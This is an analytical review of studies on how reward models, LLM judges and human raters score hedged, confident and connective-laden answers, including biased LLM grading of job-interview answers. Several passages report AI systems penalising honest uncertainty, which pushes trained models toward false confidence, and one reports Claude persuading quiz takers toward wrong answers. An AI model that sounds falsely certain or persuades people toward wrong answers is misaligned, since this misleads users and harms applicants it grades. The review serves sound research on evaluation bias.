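Many writers on RLHF assume that raters reward confidence. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that human raters favour confident, fluent answers and penalise those that admit uncertainty, and that this teaches models to make things up. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) repeats the related claim that pairwise comparisons tend to favour assertive responses. Both papers rely on earlier work for these claims and report no new measurements.

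The claim combines two effects that predict different scores:

- If raters reward confidence, boosted answers should score above plain ones, and plain ones above hedged ones.
- If raters only penalise doubt, boosted and plain answers should score about the same, with hedged ones below them.

The OpenAssistant reward model fits neither pattern exactly, since it marked down boosters as well as hedges. It preferred plain wording to emphasis, and EMBER's LLM judges ranked the three kinds of wording in the same order. The common claim therefore holds only if "confidence" means the absence of a hedge, rather than the use of words like "certainly".

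The two effects would also change a model differently during training, since a reward for confidence would encourage it to add "certainly" to its answers, while a penalty on doubt would encourage it to delete "I think" and leave a plain statement.

At first sight, Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models at different stages of training seems to favour the first explanation. They prompted GPT-3 and Llama 2 models and counted the markers in the output. The base models, which had learned only to predict text, used more hedges than boosters, as did a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on examples of good answers. The versions trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges.

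But 40 of the 49 prompts asked the model to express how certain it was. A model that has to choose between a hedge and a booster will favour the booster if hedges lower the score, even if boosters don't raise it. When the prompt contained only the question, no more than 5% of the chat models' answers included a marker. A penalty on expressing doubt would produce this result, although multiple-choice questions also encourage answers without markers.

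A missing hedge can mislead readers as much as an added booster. People relied on answers with plain openings 86% of the time, so a model that never hedges sounds confident even without emphatic words. Removing a reward bonus for "certainly" would not fix this, because it would not restore missing hedges such as "I think".

Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when people learn from experience how far to trust a system's wording. Participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant called Marvin. In each round they could rely on Marvin's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look the answer up for no points. Each version of the game had 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% to remove careless players.

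When Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In another version, it gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. Participants' accuracy was 76% in those rounds and rose to only 86% later, when the wording was reliable. When Marvin instead hedged five correct answers, accuracy was lower at first, at 66%, but then rose to 98%.

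The groups were small, but the results suggest that people recover from too much doubt more easily than from false confidence. A reward model that penalises every hedge pushes the model in training toward false confidence, the error with the longer-lasting harm.

### Newer reward models

The OpenAssistant model dates from 2023, and later reward models are much better at identifying good answers. Fein and colleagues tested it alongside four newer models that were near the state of the art, three from the Skywork family and one from the research institute AllenAI.

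The experiment used about 27,000 questions from four datasets: GSM8K-MC (school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and selected reasoning tasks from BigBench. Each answer had a plain version and a version that opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Accuracy was the share of comparisons in which the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one.

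Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The last two columns of the table are simple averages across the four datasets.

| Reward model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
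| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models, at the time of the study. Although it performed well on ordinary comparisons, it scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time overall and 73.5% of the time on mathematics questions. EMBER's judges showed a similar weakness despite their high accuracy on plain answers.

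Overall, all five reward models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, which fails all three standards for a fair grader. The only exception on an individual dataset was on PlausibleQA, where AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

The newer models penalized hedges almost regardless of whether they judged the answer correct. A grader that used hedges sensibly would prefer the hedged version of an answer it judged wrong. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked that answer above the wrong one, and 98.6% of the time when it had ranked it below.

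Explicit confidence labels gave a somewhat better result. Following an earlier experiment by Leng and colleagues with numerical confidence scores, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers. They then measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and its ability to pick out the correct answer. It was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but close to zero for the other two models. Skywork-Llama-8B's scores for confidence labels therefore depended somewhat on whether it could pick out the correct answer, even though it penalised the hedge almost regardless of that ability.

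The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, but it also started lowest, at only about half right on the plain answers. Its results also cast doubt on the size of the gap that Zhou and colleagues found, which implies that the model should prefer plain wording to a hedge 99.7% of the time. With the complete answers in this experiment, it preferred the plain version of a correct answer in only 49% to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether it had ranked the answer correctly. The penalty was in the same direction, but its size depended heavily on the test materials.

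Part of the penalty could arise because hedges make answers longer. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues made correct mathematics solutions nearly three times as long, which lowered the newer models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. A bias against longer answers may well contribute to these models' penalty for hedges. However, length can't explain the OpenAssistant model's penalty, because that model gained 34 points from the longer solutions and still scored hedged answers lower.

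An equally long opening that expressed certainty would have helped separate the two effects in the newer models. Fein and colleagues did not include boosters, so their results also can't show whether these models penalise doubt or reward confidence.

The results also do not show that newer reward models learned the penalty for hedges from people. The Skywork developers used both people and AI systems to curate their preference data. EMBER found that LLM judges also mark down hedges, so AI-generated labels could pass on a penalty that human raters do not share, or strengthen a weak human preference.

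### How tone affects human ratings

The audit of preference data compared texts that differed in many ways, whereas Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied the tone. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some outputs, they gave the model a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or "cautious, defensive and uncertain". For others, they gave no instruction about tone.

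One group of crowdworkers rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second group looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive the output was. The researchers themselves checked 300 outputs for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error. The main analysis excluded refusals.

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
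|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious outputs, where the researchers found the fewest. In the authoritative outputs, the crowdworkers reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. They showed the same tendency when checking whether an output misrepresented the information in the request.

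These crowdworkers were instructed to check facts using Wikipedia or Google and to judge each type of error separately. But they earned £0.60 per pair of outputs, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to check two texts for seven types of error, so many of them probably relied on how trustworthy the text sounded.

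The researchers' own figures are less reliable because each rate is based on about 60 outputs or fewer. The 300 outputs were split among five instructions, two of which concerned the complexity of the language. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% amounts to roughly eight errors and could be due to chance. The pattern that suggests an effect of tone is in the crowdworkers' figures, which come from a larger sample.

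Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality. Claims that raters reward confidence often rest on this kind of evidence, but the correlation has several possible explanations. Good answers may sound more assertive. The study also asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and persuasive responses can be expected to receive higher ratings.

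The cautious outputs were worse in other ways too. The instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make the outputs shorter. In one example, a user asks how to make sloe gin, and the model replies that it doesn't know much about that but can explain how to make regular gin. A rater who gives this reply a low score is penalising the failure to answer the question rather than the hedge.

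Raters still seem to have penalized doubt more than they rewarded confidence. The instruction to be authoritative raised quality scores only slightly, while the instruction to be cautious produced the lowest scores. Hosking and colleagues suggest that training on such ratings could make models more assertive. They found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the two models also differed in size, developer and training data.

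### Rating an answer and checking it

EMBER's human graders marked plain and hedged answers with almost equal accuracy, which seems to conflict with these results. The results may differ because rating an answer and checking it are different tasks. Hosking and colleagues found some support for this in an earlier experiment with 900 outputs. People who rated only quality gave much more weight to refusals than to factual errors. When people looked for specific errors first, their quality scores were more closely related to those errors.

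But this distinction can't be the whole explanation, because tone also influenced the people who looked for errors in the later experiment. EMBER's graders only had to compare each answer with a reference answer, while the crowdworkers had to find the evidence for each claim themselves. The difference between the two results may therefore depend less on whether people are rating or checking than on how much work checking takes.

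The same crowdworkers also had trouble separating relevance from factuality. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a request with a response to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. If a poor overall impression can lower a factuality judgement, an uncertain tone might too.

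An experiment on persuasion indirectly supports the idea that people rely on tone when they can't check a claim. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers and banned them from searching the web. Each participant chatted with a partner who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward the wrong answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human partners who earned money for persuading them.

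An analysis of the conversations suggested that Claude's greater expressed conviction was one reason. This evidence is correlational, because Liu and colleagues did not vary conviction while keeping the arguments the same. The overall result is also limited evidence about tone. Participants followed Claude toward the right answer almost twice as often (88.6%) as toward the wrong one, so they were clearly responding to more than how sure it sounded.

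Like the quiz takers, people who label preference data often have to choose between two plausible answers without an answer key. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that time pressure can lead them to use superficial features, and that a forced choice can hide their uncertainty. It recommends adding options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge". A rater who couldn't tell which answer was right would then not have to choose by tone.

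The most direct test would show the same people minimal pairs, with and without a reference answer, and ask which version they prefer and which is correct. EMBER's graders only checked correctness, and they had a reference answer. Hosking and colleagues used separate groups for rating and checking, and their outputs differed in much more than a marker.

Annotation instructions can also require annotators to judge whether a hedge was justified. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring honesty separately from instruction following. The annotator must assess whether the response's confidence matches its correctness, and the prompt lists "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty. A response without such signs counts as confident, which is also how Zhou and colleagues' participants treated plain statements. A hedge on a wrong answer can earn credit under this scoring,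 but only if the annotator can tell that the answer is wrong.

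## Correlational studies of connectives and style

The experiments described so far added hedges or boosters to a text and measured the change in its score. No published experiment appears to have done the same with connectives alone. Most of the evidence on connectives such as "therefore" comes from studies that count them in existing texts and compare the counts with scores. These studies found only small and inconsistent differences between LLM judges and people, and they cannot show whether adding a connective would change a score.

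### Why researchers count connectives

Counting connectives in texts that already have scores takes much less work than adding them to answers, because someone has to check that each added "therefore" makes sense. A program can add "I think" to thousands of answers without this check. Counting requires only a word list and the scored texts, and essay-scoring researchers were using features of this kind long before LLMs.

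These studies usually report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A positive correlation between connectives and scores could arise because the grader rewards connectives, because longer texts score higher and contain more connectives, or because skilled writers both argue better and link their sentences more often. A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret, because a grader could reward well-placed connectives and penalise misplaced ones equally.

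### Bridge: differences between judges and people

The most detailed study is by Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. Their method, Bridge, compares a judge's ratings with human ratings of the same answers and estimates which features of the text explain the difference. It assumes that

Z_judge = β·Z_human + γᵀX

Z_human is a hidden score for how good people find an answer, and Z_judge is a hidden score for how good the judge finds it. X is a list of the answer's features, such as its length and its number of causal markers. β measures how strongly Z_judge changes with Z_human, and γ contains one coefficient for each feature.

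To find Z_judge, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated how likely the judge was to give each rating. They read these probabilities from the GPT models and, for each of the other judges, estimated them by sampling 50 verdicts. With only two ratings, Z_judge is the log-odds of the higher one, so a probability of 73% corresponds to a score of 1. They then chose the β and γ that best explained the human ratings.

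The study started with 47 features, including counts of five types of connective: additive ("furthermore"), contrastive ("however"), causal ("therefore"), example ("for example") and summary ("overall"). It did not include hedges or boosters. It merged closely correlated features and standardized the rest, so each coefficient corresponds to an increase of one standard deviation in that feature.

The answers came from two public datasets:

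- BigGen Bench tests language models on a wide range of tasks. The study used 695 prompts from 77 tasks, each with responses from four models. People scored the responses from 1 to 5 using detailed rubrics.
- Chatbot Arena records which of two anonymous chatbots' answers a user preferred, or whether they tied. The study used 5,000 of its prompts, and X was the difference between the two answers' features.

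The six judges were three GPT models, Llama-3.1-8B, and two models built for grading (Selene-1-Mini and Prometheus-v2). The table shows the coefficients for causal markers.

| Judge | BigGen Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.19 (significant) | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.07 | 0.11 |

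On BigGen Bench, all six judges' coefficients were negative, so people valued causal markers slightly more than the judges did. Of these, only GPT-4.1-nano's was significant after correction for testing many features. GPT-4-turbo, a seventh judge in the appendix, also had a significant coefficient (−0.13).

These differences are small. Suppose GPT-4.1-nano has a 50% chance of rating an answer above a certain level. For an answer that people like equally well but that has one standard deviation more causal markers, the chance would be about 45%. An increase of one standard deviation in length would lower the chance from 50% to 30%, because the judge's coefficient for length was −0.83.

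### What the coefficients leave open

γ measures how a judge *differs* from people, not the total effect of a marker on the judge's score. Suppose β is 1 and the coefficient for causal markers is −0.2. If extra markers come with a rise of 0.5 in the human score, the judge's score rises by 0.3. If they make no difference to people, the judge's score falls by 0.2. The same coefficient can therefore describe a judge that rewards "therefore" and one that penalises it. A coefficient of zero would not show that the judge ignores the word either, since it may simply share a human preference. Such a judge would still fail the invariance standard.

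The six negative coefficients are also weaker evidence than six separate studies would be, because Maia Polo and colleagues compared all the judges' ratings of the same answers with the same human ratings. If those human raters were unusually fond of causal markers, every judge would appear to undervalue the markers. Before correction for multiple tests, five of the six coefficients were significant at the 5% level. But the analysis tested 31 features for each judge, so one or two per judge would be expected to pass that threshold by chance.

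Each coefficient is in the units of that judge's own score, and a judge that gives more extreme probabilities has a wider range of scores, so the figures don't show that GPT-4.1-nano is twice as biased as GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1-nano's coefficients were larger than GPT-4.1's for most features that showed a significant difference, including length and sentiment.

Connectives may also affect some of the other features in the model. Bridge includes GPT-4o-mini's ratings of each answer's coherence, clarity and fluency. If "therefore" makes an answer seem more coherent, part of its effect will appear under coherence instead of causal markers.

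A check by Maia Polo and colleagues shows that an effect can easily be attributed to the wrong feature. They told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to responses with headers, then used Bridge to look for this bias. The coefficient was −1.0 for headers but −3.1 for lists. The judge may have marked down lists as well, since it tended to do so under other instructions too. Either way, someone who saw only the coefficients would have guessed the wrong instruction. Maia Polo and colleagues describe their estimates as associations rather than causal effects.

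On Chatbot Arena, the coefficients for causal markers were positive, but no type of connective had a significant effect. The estimates were much less precise than on BigGen Bench, so the lack of significant effects is not good evidence that judges and people agree. GPT-4.1-nano's coefficient of 0.20 was about as large as its significant one on BigGen Bench, but it was not significant even before the correction.

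The coefficients may also differ by topic in ways the overall figures don't show. Maia Polo and colleagues found that the coefficients for example markers were positive for all seven judges on technical questions, from 0.21 to 0.64, and negative for all seven on other questions, from −0.12 to −0.33. None of these coefficients was significant after the correction, so they only justify testing "for example" separately on technical and non-technical answers.

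### Essay scores and the length of the essay

Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, both now several generations old, grade school essays that two human raters had already graded. The essays were 1,783 opinion pieces about computers and 1,569 stories about patience. The table shows how the scores correlated with word count and the number of transition phrases, such as "however" and "therefore".

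| Grader | Opinion: length | Opinion: transitions | Story: length | Story: transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater 1 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Human rater 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Kundu and Barbosa conclude that people are better than LLMs at judging how connecting words support an essay's logic and story. But they count transition phrases without measuring whether the writer used them well, and they don't adjust the counts for length.

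Length alone could produce nearly all of these correlations. If transition phrases mattered only because longer essays contain more of them, their correlation with scores would be

r(score, transitions) = r(score, length) × r(length, transitions)

If the correlation between length and transitions was 0.48 for the opinion pieces, the formula predicts 0.36 for both human raters, 0.32 for Llama 2 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5, all within 0.05 of the actual figures. For the stories, a value of 0.57 gives predictions within 0.03. Writing ability could create a similar pattern if it led to both longer essays and more transitions. In either case, the figures are not evidence that any of the graders responded to the transition phrases themselves.

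Connectives may still have affected GPT-3.5's scores, despite the low correlations. It gave the opinion pieces an average of 1.9 out of 6, with a standard deviation of only 0.56, and its scores correlated weakly with the human ones (0.21 and 0.23). Scores that vary so little and agree so poorly with other measures of quality are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

Bridge handles length better because its model includes length as a variable. But its connective features are raw counts, and the adjustment assumes that length has a steady effect. If a judge gives longer answers higher scores up to a point and then lower ones, some of the effect of length could appear as an effect of connectives. A count per 100 words, compared among answers of similar length, would be easier to interpret.

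Some prompts explicitly encourage LLM essay graders to reward length. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (Hou, Ciuba and Li, 2025) gave judges ten measurements of each essay, including its number of words, sentences and nouns, and told them that higher values usually go with higher grades. This made Mistral 7B, a small open model, agree more with human graders, but slightly reduced GPT-4's average agreement on the same kind of essays that Kundu and Barbosa used. With such a prompt, a longer essay can gain marks for its length, which makes any correlation between marks and connectives even harder to interpret.

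### Complex writing in research abstracts

Other studies measure style more broadly. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined 99,277 articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality. They used the average of the scores that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini had given each article based on its title and abstract. Their main measure of complexity was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which rises with word and sentence length.

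ChatGPT gave higher scores to more complex abstracts in 23 of 34 subject areas. Experts did so in only nine areas and gave lower scores to more complex abstracts in six, including education and several humanities subjects. In clinical medicine, complexity correlated at 0.329 with ChatGPT's scores and at 0.124 with expert scores on a sample of 500 articles. In psychology, the figures were 0.294 and 0.137.

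The expert scores are imperfect because the assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist. For most of the analysis, Kousha and Thelwall gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it. For the smaller samples, Thelwall estimated the individual scores himself.

Noise in a set of scores weakens its correlations. The ChatGPT scores combined several requests to three models, which removes much of the noise. They should therefore correlate more strongly with style than a single expert's scores, even if style affects both equally. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about averaging several models' marks.

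But noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If two experts' scores for the same articles had a correlation of 0.5, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.329 to about 0.23, which is still well above 0.124. Noise also can't explain why experts in some subjects gave *lower* scores to more complex abstracts.

ChatGPT's scores may still have reflected the research rather than the style. Technical studies tend to need longer words, so a model that rates technical work highly would appear to favor complex prose. Kousha and Thelwall say their analysis does not establish cause and effect. Separating the effects of research and style would require both ChatGPT and experts to score simpler and more complex versions of the same abstract.

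The study did not count connectives, but they can affect its measure of complexity. Joining two ten-word sentences with "so" makes one sentence of 21 words, which raises the Flesch–Kincaid level by about four school grades. Starting the second sentence with "therefore" instead barely changes the average sentence length. This means a preference for complex writing could favour some connectives more than others.

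Corsi and colleagues tested newer judges on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They measured 33 features of each assignment, covering vocabulary, sentence structure, cohesion, errors and length. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave more credit for linguistic features than human markers did. This finding is about linguistic features in general, so it doesn't show that connectives earned higher marks.

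*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French language exams, found that the scoring models' correlations with linguistic features were only about 0.02 higher on average than those of individual human raters.

### Rubrics that ask for connectives

A scoring rubric may require a higher score for an essay with more connectives. ELLIPSE, a collection of about 6,500 essays by English learners in American schools, has a separate score for cohesion. Hou and colleagues reproduce its rubric, in which the top score requires a variety of effective cohesive devices, including "transitional words and phrases". A score of 3 is for essays that use a limited range of these devices, sometimes repetitively or mechanically.

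Language tests commonly score how well an essay is organised and connected. *Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) compared the ELLIPSE rubric with those of four major English exams, including IELTS and TOEFL, and found that all five cover this. A judge with such a rubric is following instructions when it gives credit for a well-placed "however". The invariance standard would count that credit as bias, so it is the wrong standard for this task.

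The ELLIPSE rubric also implies that adding a few good connectives may raise a writer's score, while overusing them, such as by starting every sentence with "moreover", may lower it. A simple correlation measures only a steady rise or fall, so it could be close to zero even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

The rubric can also explain differences between studies. The judges on BigGen Bench had a detailed rubric, while those on Chatbot Arena chose the better answer without one. A fair comparison of how the judges treat connectives would need the same instructions for both sets of answers.

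### The experiment that is missing

The closest experiment is also by Wang and colleagues, who shuffled the sentences in students' essays and had several models score the results. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were sensitive to the essays' organisation, while older models based on BERT had trouble detecting it. Shuffling keeps every connective but puts many of them in the wrong place, so a grader that only counted connectives would give the same score. However, shuffling also disrupts the order of the ideas, which may be the main reason for a lower score.

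*Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026) tested how deleting individual connectives affects models that identify how the parts of a conversation relate to each other. For a model based on Llama 3, deleting *sorekara* ("and then") changed 15 of 46 predictions that one event followed another. Deleting *dakara* ("so") made no substantial difference. The models could apparently recognise some relations without the connective, but the study did not ask them to grade anything.

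A test of grading would need at least four versions of each answer:

| Version | Second sentence, after "Air pressure is lower on a high mountain." |
|---|---|
| No connective | Water boils below 100 °C there. |
| Suitable connective | Therefore, water boils below 100 °C there. |
| Unsuitable connective | However, water boils below 100 °C there. |
| Extra word, no connective | Water boils below 100 °C up there. |

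The last version controls for length. If "therefore" and "up" raise the score equally, the judge is probably responding to the extra word. If "therefore" raises the score but "however" lowers it, the score depends on the logic of the answer. If both connectives raise the score but "up" does not, the judge rewards connectives whether or not they make sense.

The experiment should also include wrong answers, such as "Therefore, water boils above 100 °C there." If a judge scores this higher than the same claim without "therefore", it is counting the appearance of reasoning as evidence for a false conclusion, which would be a more serious fault than giving correct answers a small bonus for connectives.

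Connectives can add information, so people would have to check each version. "She moved to Velin because it has mild winters" suggests that she likes mild winters, while "She moved to Velin, but it has mild winters" suggests the opposite. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) uses 740 sentences about invented things to test whether language models draw such conclusions. Adding a connective is safest where readers already agree on how the sentences are related. The checkers should also look for awkward wording, which caused at least part of the apparent penalty for hedges in Datta and Baitalik's pilot.

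Studies should report results separately for causal, contrastive, additive and sequential connectives, and vary how many appear in longer texts to find where helpful use becomes excessive. Each judge should grade the texts under two rubrics, one that mentions cohesion and one that covers only accuracy. Reward models cannot take a rubric, but they can score the same texts, and human graders' scores would provide a comparison.

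The effect of one word may be small, so the experiment would need many texts. If the effect was similar in every text and the judge's scores varied between runs as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did in the conference-paper reviews, about 380 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. If the scores varied as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash's did, the experiment would need about 2,400 pairs. Averaging several scores for each version would reduce the number of texts needed.

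## Experiments on the automated grading of people

LLMs also grade job applicants and students, who can lose an offer or a mark because of how they word an answer. In the main experiment, all seven models scored hedged interview answers lower than direct ones, but the answers also differed in other ways. The penalty would probably add little to any gap between women and men. Tests of exam graders have mostly examined other changes to answers, such as padding and slang, and their results depend heavily on how the grader works.

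### Hedged answers in simulated job interviews

For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues collected 100 interview questions for software engineers from Indeed and two other websites. The questions cover ten categories, such as problem solving and time management. Each question has a hedged answer, with wording such as "I think" or "it seems", and a "confident" answer, which is simply a direct statement. According to the paper's account of the method, GPT-4o produced the variations and the researchers checked them by hand, but another passage describes both answers as human-generated.

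In each simulated interview, a model rated the answers to ten random questions for clarity, relevance and depth on a scale of 1 to 5. It then reread all the answers along with its ratings and reasons, and decided whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations or not advance. Each model conducted 20 interviews with hedged answers and 20 with confident ones.

| Model | Confident | Hedged | Gap |
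|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.74 | 2.44 | 1.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.07 | 2.42 | 0.65 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 3.44 | 2.80 | 0.64 |
| Command R+ 104B | 3.25 | 2.65 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 | 2.25 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 14B | 3.39 | 2.86 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 3.24 | 2.83 | 0.41 |

The paper's table gives Phi-4 a confident score of 3.89, but this looks like a misprint because the overall average and a later table both imply 3.39.

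Across the seven models, confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610, a gap of 0.666 points. The abstract describes the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but that figure uses the wrong baseline:

- 0.666 / 2.610 = 25.5%, which is how much *higher* the confident answers scored.
- 0.666 / 3.276 = 20.3%, which is how much *lower* the hedged answers scored.

Even the 20% figure depends on the scale starting at 1. If the same ratings ran from 0 to 4, the drop would be 29%, so it is more useful to describe it as two-thirds of a point.

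A gap of that size can determine whether a candidate advances. The paper's appendix mentions a cut-off score of 3.0. On average, six of the seven models scored confident answers above 3.0, and none scored hedged answers above it. The models also favoured the confident candidates in their hiring decisions.

Llama 3.3 70B's penalty was twice that of any other model, and excluding that model would reduce the average gap to 0.56. Model size doesn't explain the larger penalty, since Command R+ is bigger and had a typical one. Kharchenko and colleagues acknowledge that most of these models were much smaller than the best commercial systems of the time, which may behave differently.

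### Reasons for the lower scores

Kharchenko and colleagues also analysed six of the models' explanations for their hiring decisions, using 11 hedged and 11 confident interviews per model. The most common criticism was a lack of detail, which appeared in the explanations for 60 of the 66 hedged interviews and 53 of the 66 confident ones. Llama 3.3 70B's explanations included praise for the clarity of eight confident candidates and no hedged ones. They described seven confident candidates, but only two hedged ones, as having at least a basic technical understanding.

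The paper concludes that the models mistake cautious language for incompetence. Llama 3.3 70B's comments fit that reading, but they are weak evidence of what caused the scores. The model generated them with its own ratings as input, so they may be justifications for low scores it had already given.

Some of the complaints may also have been fair. In one sample pair, about handling several projects at once, both candidates set priorities, but only the confident one mentions "task management tools". Another question asks for the candidate's greatest strength. The confident answer names it, while the hedged one offers "one of my strengths", which doesn't quite answer the question. Because of such differences, these pairs isolate the effect of hedging less well than pairs that differ only by an added "I think". Kharchenko and colleagues report no ratings by human interviewers, which would have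 helped show how much of the gap came from content.

### Three attempts to remove the penalty

Kharchenko and colleagues tried three corrections. The first was an instruction to give equally strong answers the same rating whether or not they contained hedges. The second added three pairs of answers that deserved equal ratings and told the model to explain its reasoning. The third was further training (fine-tuning) to make the model treat the two versions of an answer alike. The table shows the gap that remained after each correction.

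| Model | No correction | Instruction | Instruction, examples and reasoning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Command R+ 104B | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |

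The instruction reduced the average gap by about 11%, and the second method reduced it by 23%, but neither helped every model. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B had larger gaps under the second method than with no correction, though with 20 interviews per condition some of these changes may be noise.

Fine-tuning appears to work best. In the five models the researchers fine-tuned, it reduced the average gap by 59%, from 0.551 to 0.228. The reported reduction of 65.8% compares the average over seven models before fine-tuning with the average over five after it. The researchers lacked the computing resources to fine-tune the other two, Command R+ and Llama 3.3 70B, and the Llama model had by far the largest penalty.

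There is a more serious problem with what the fine-tuning rewarded. The training objective penalised differences between the two versions in their scores, in the probabilities of each rating and in the model's internal representations. A final term penalised high scores in general:

0.1 × 0.1 × (s_hedged² + s_confident²)

Nothing in the objective rewarded accurate grading. A model that gave every answer a 1 would have no gap between versions and the smallest possible final term, so it would satisfy the objective perfectly but be useless as an interviewer. The final term has a small weight, and there is no sign that the models went that far. But every answer in the benchmark was meant to be good, so the reported gaps cannot show whether the fine-tuned models could still tell good answers from bad. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers kept the test questions out of the training.

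### How much the penalty could add to a gender gap

Kharchenko and colleagues present the penalty for hedging as a possible source of discrimination against women. They cite a thesis by Arnell on job interviews, in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. That gap of 1.78 is far smaller than the gap between the benchmark's hedged and confident answers. In the paper's three sample pairs, the hedged answers contain 3 hedges in 50 words, or 60 per 1,000, and the confident answers contain none.

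If the penalty grew in proportion to the number of hedges, the expected gap between women and men would be

0.666 × 1.78 / 60 ≈ 0.02 points

on the five-point scale. For Llama 3.3 70B it would be about 0.04. Three pairs are a small basis for this estimate, but a different assumption gives a similar result. Suppose that a model takes off 0.666 points for any answer with at least one hedge, however many there are, and that hedges occur at random. The gap would then be at most about 0.02 points, whatever the length of the answers.

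Suppose that candidates' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that half the men pass. A shift of 0.02 points would then mean that 48.4% of equally qualified women pass. That difference could matter to a company that screens many thousands of applicants, but it is much smaller than the headline figure of 25.6% suggests.

The effect would also depend on which hedges the grader penalised. In Arnell's data, women used more hedging verbs, such as "I think" (10.95 per 1,000 words against 6.96 for men), while men used slightly more hedging adverbs and modal verbs, such as "perhaps" and "might". A grader that penalised only hedging verbs could produce a gap about twice as large, while one that penalised only the adverbs and modal verbs would slightly favour women.

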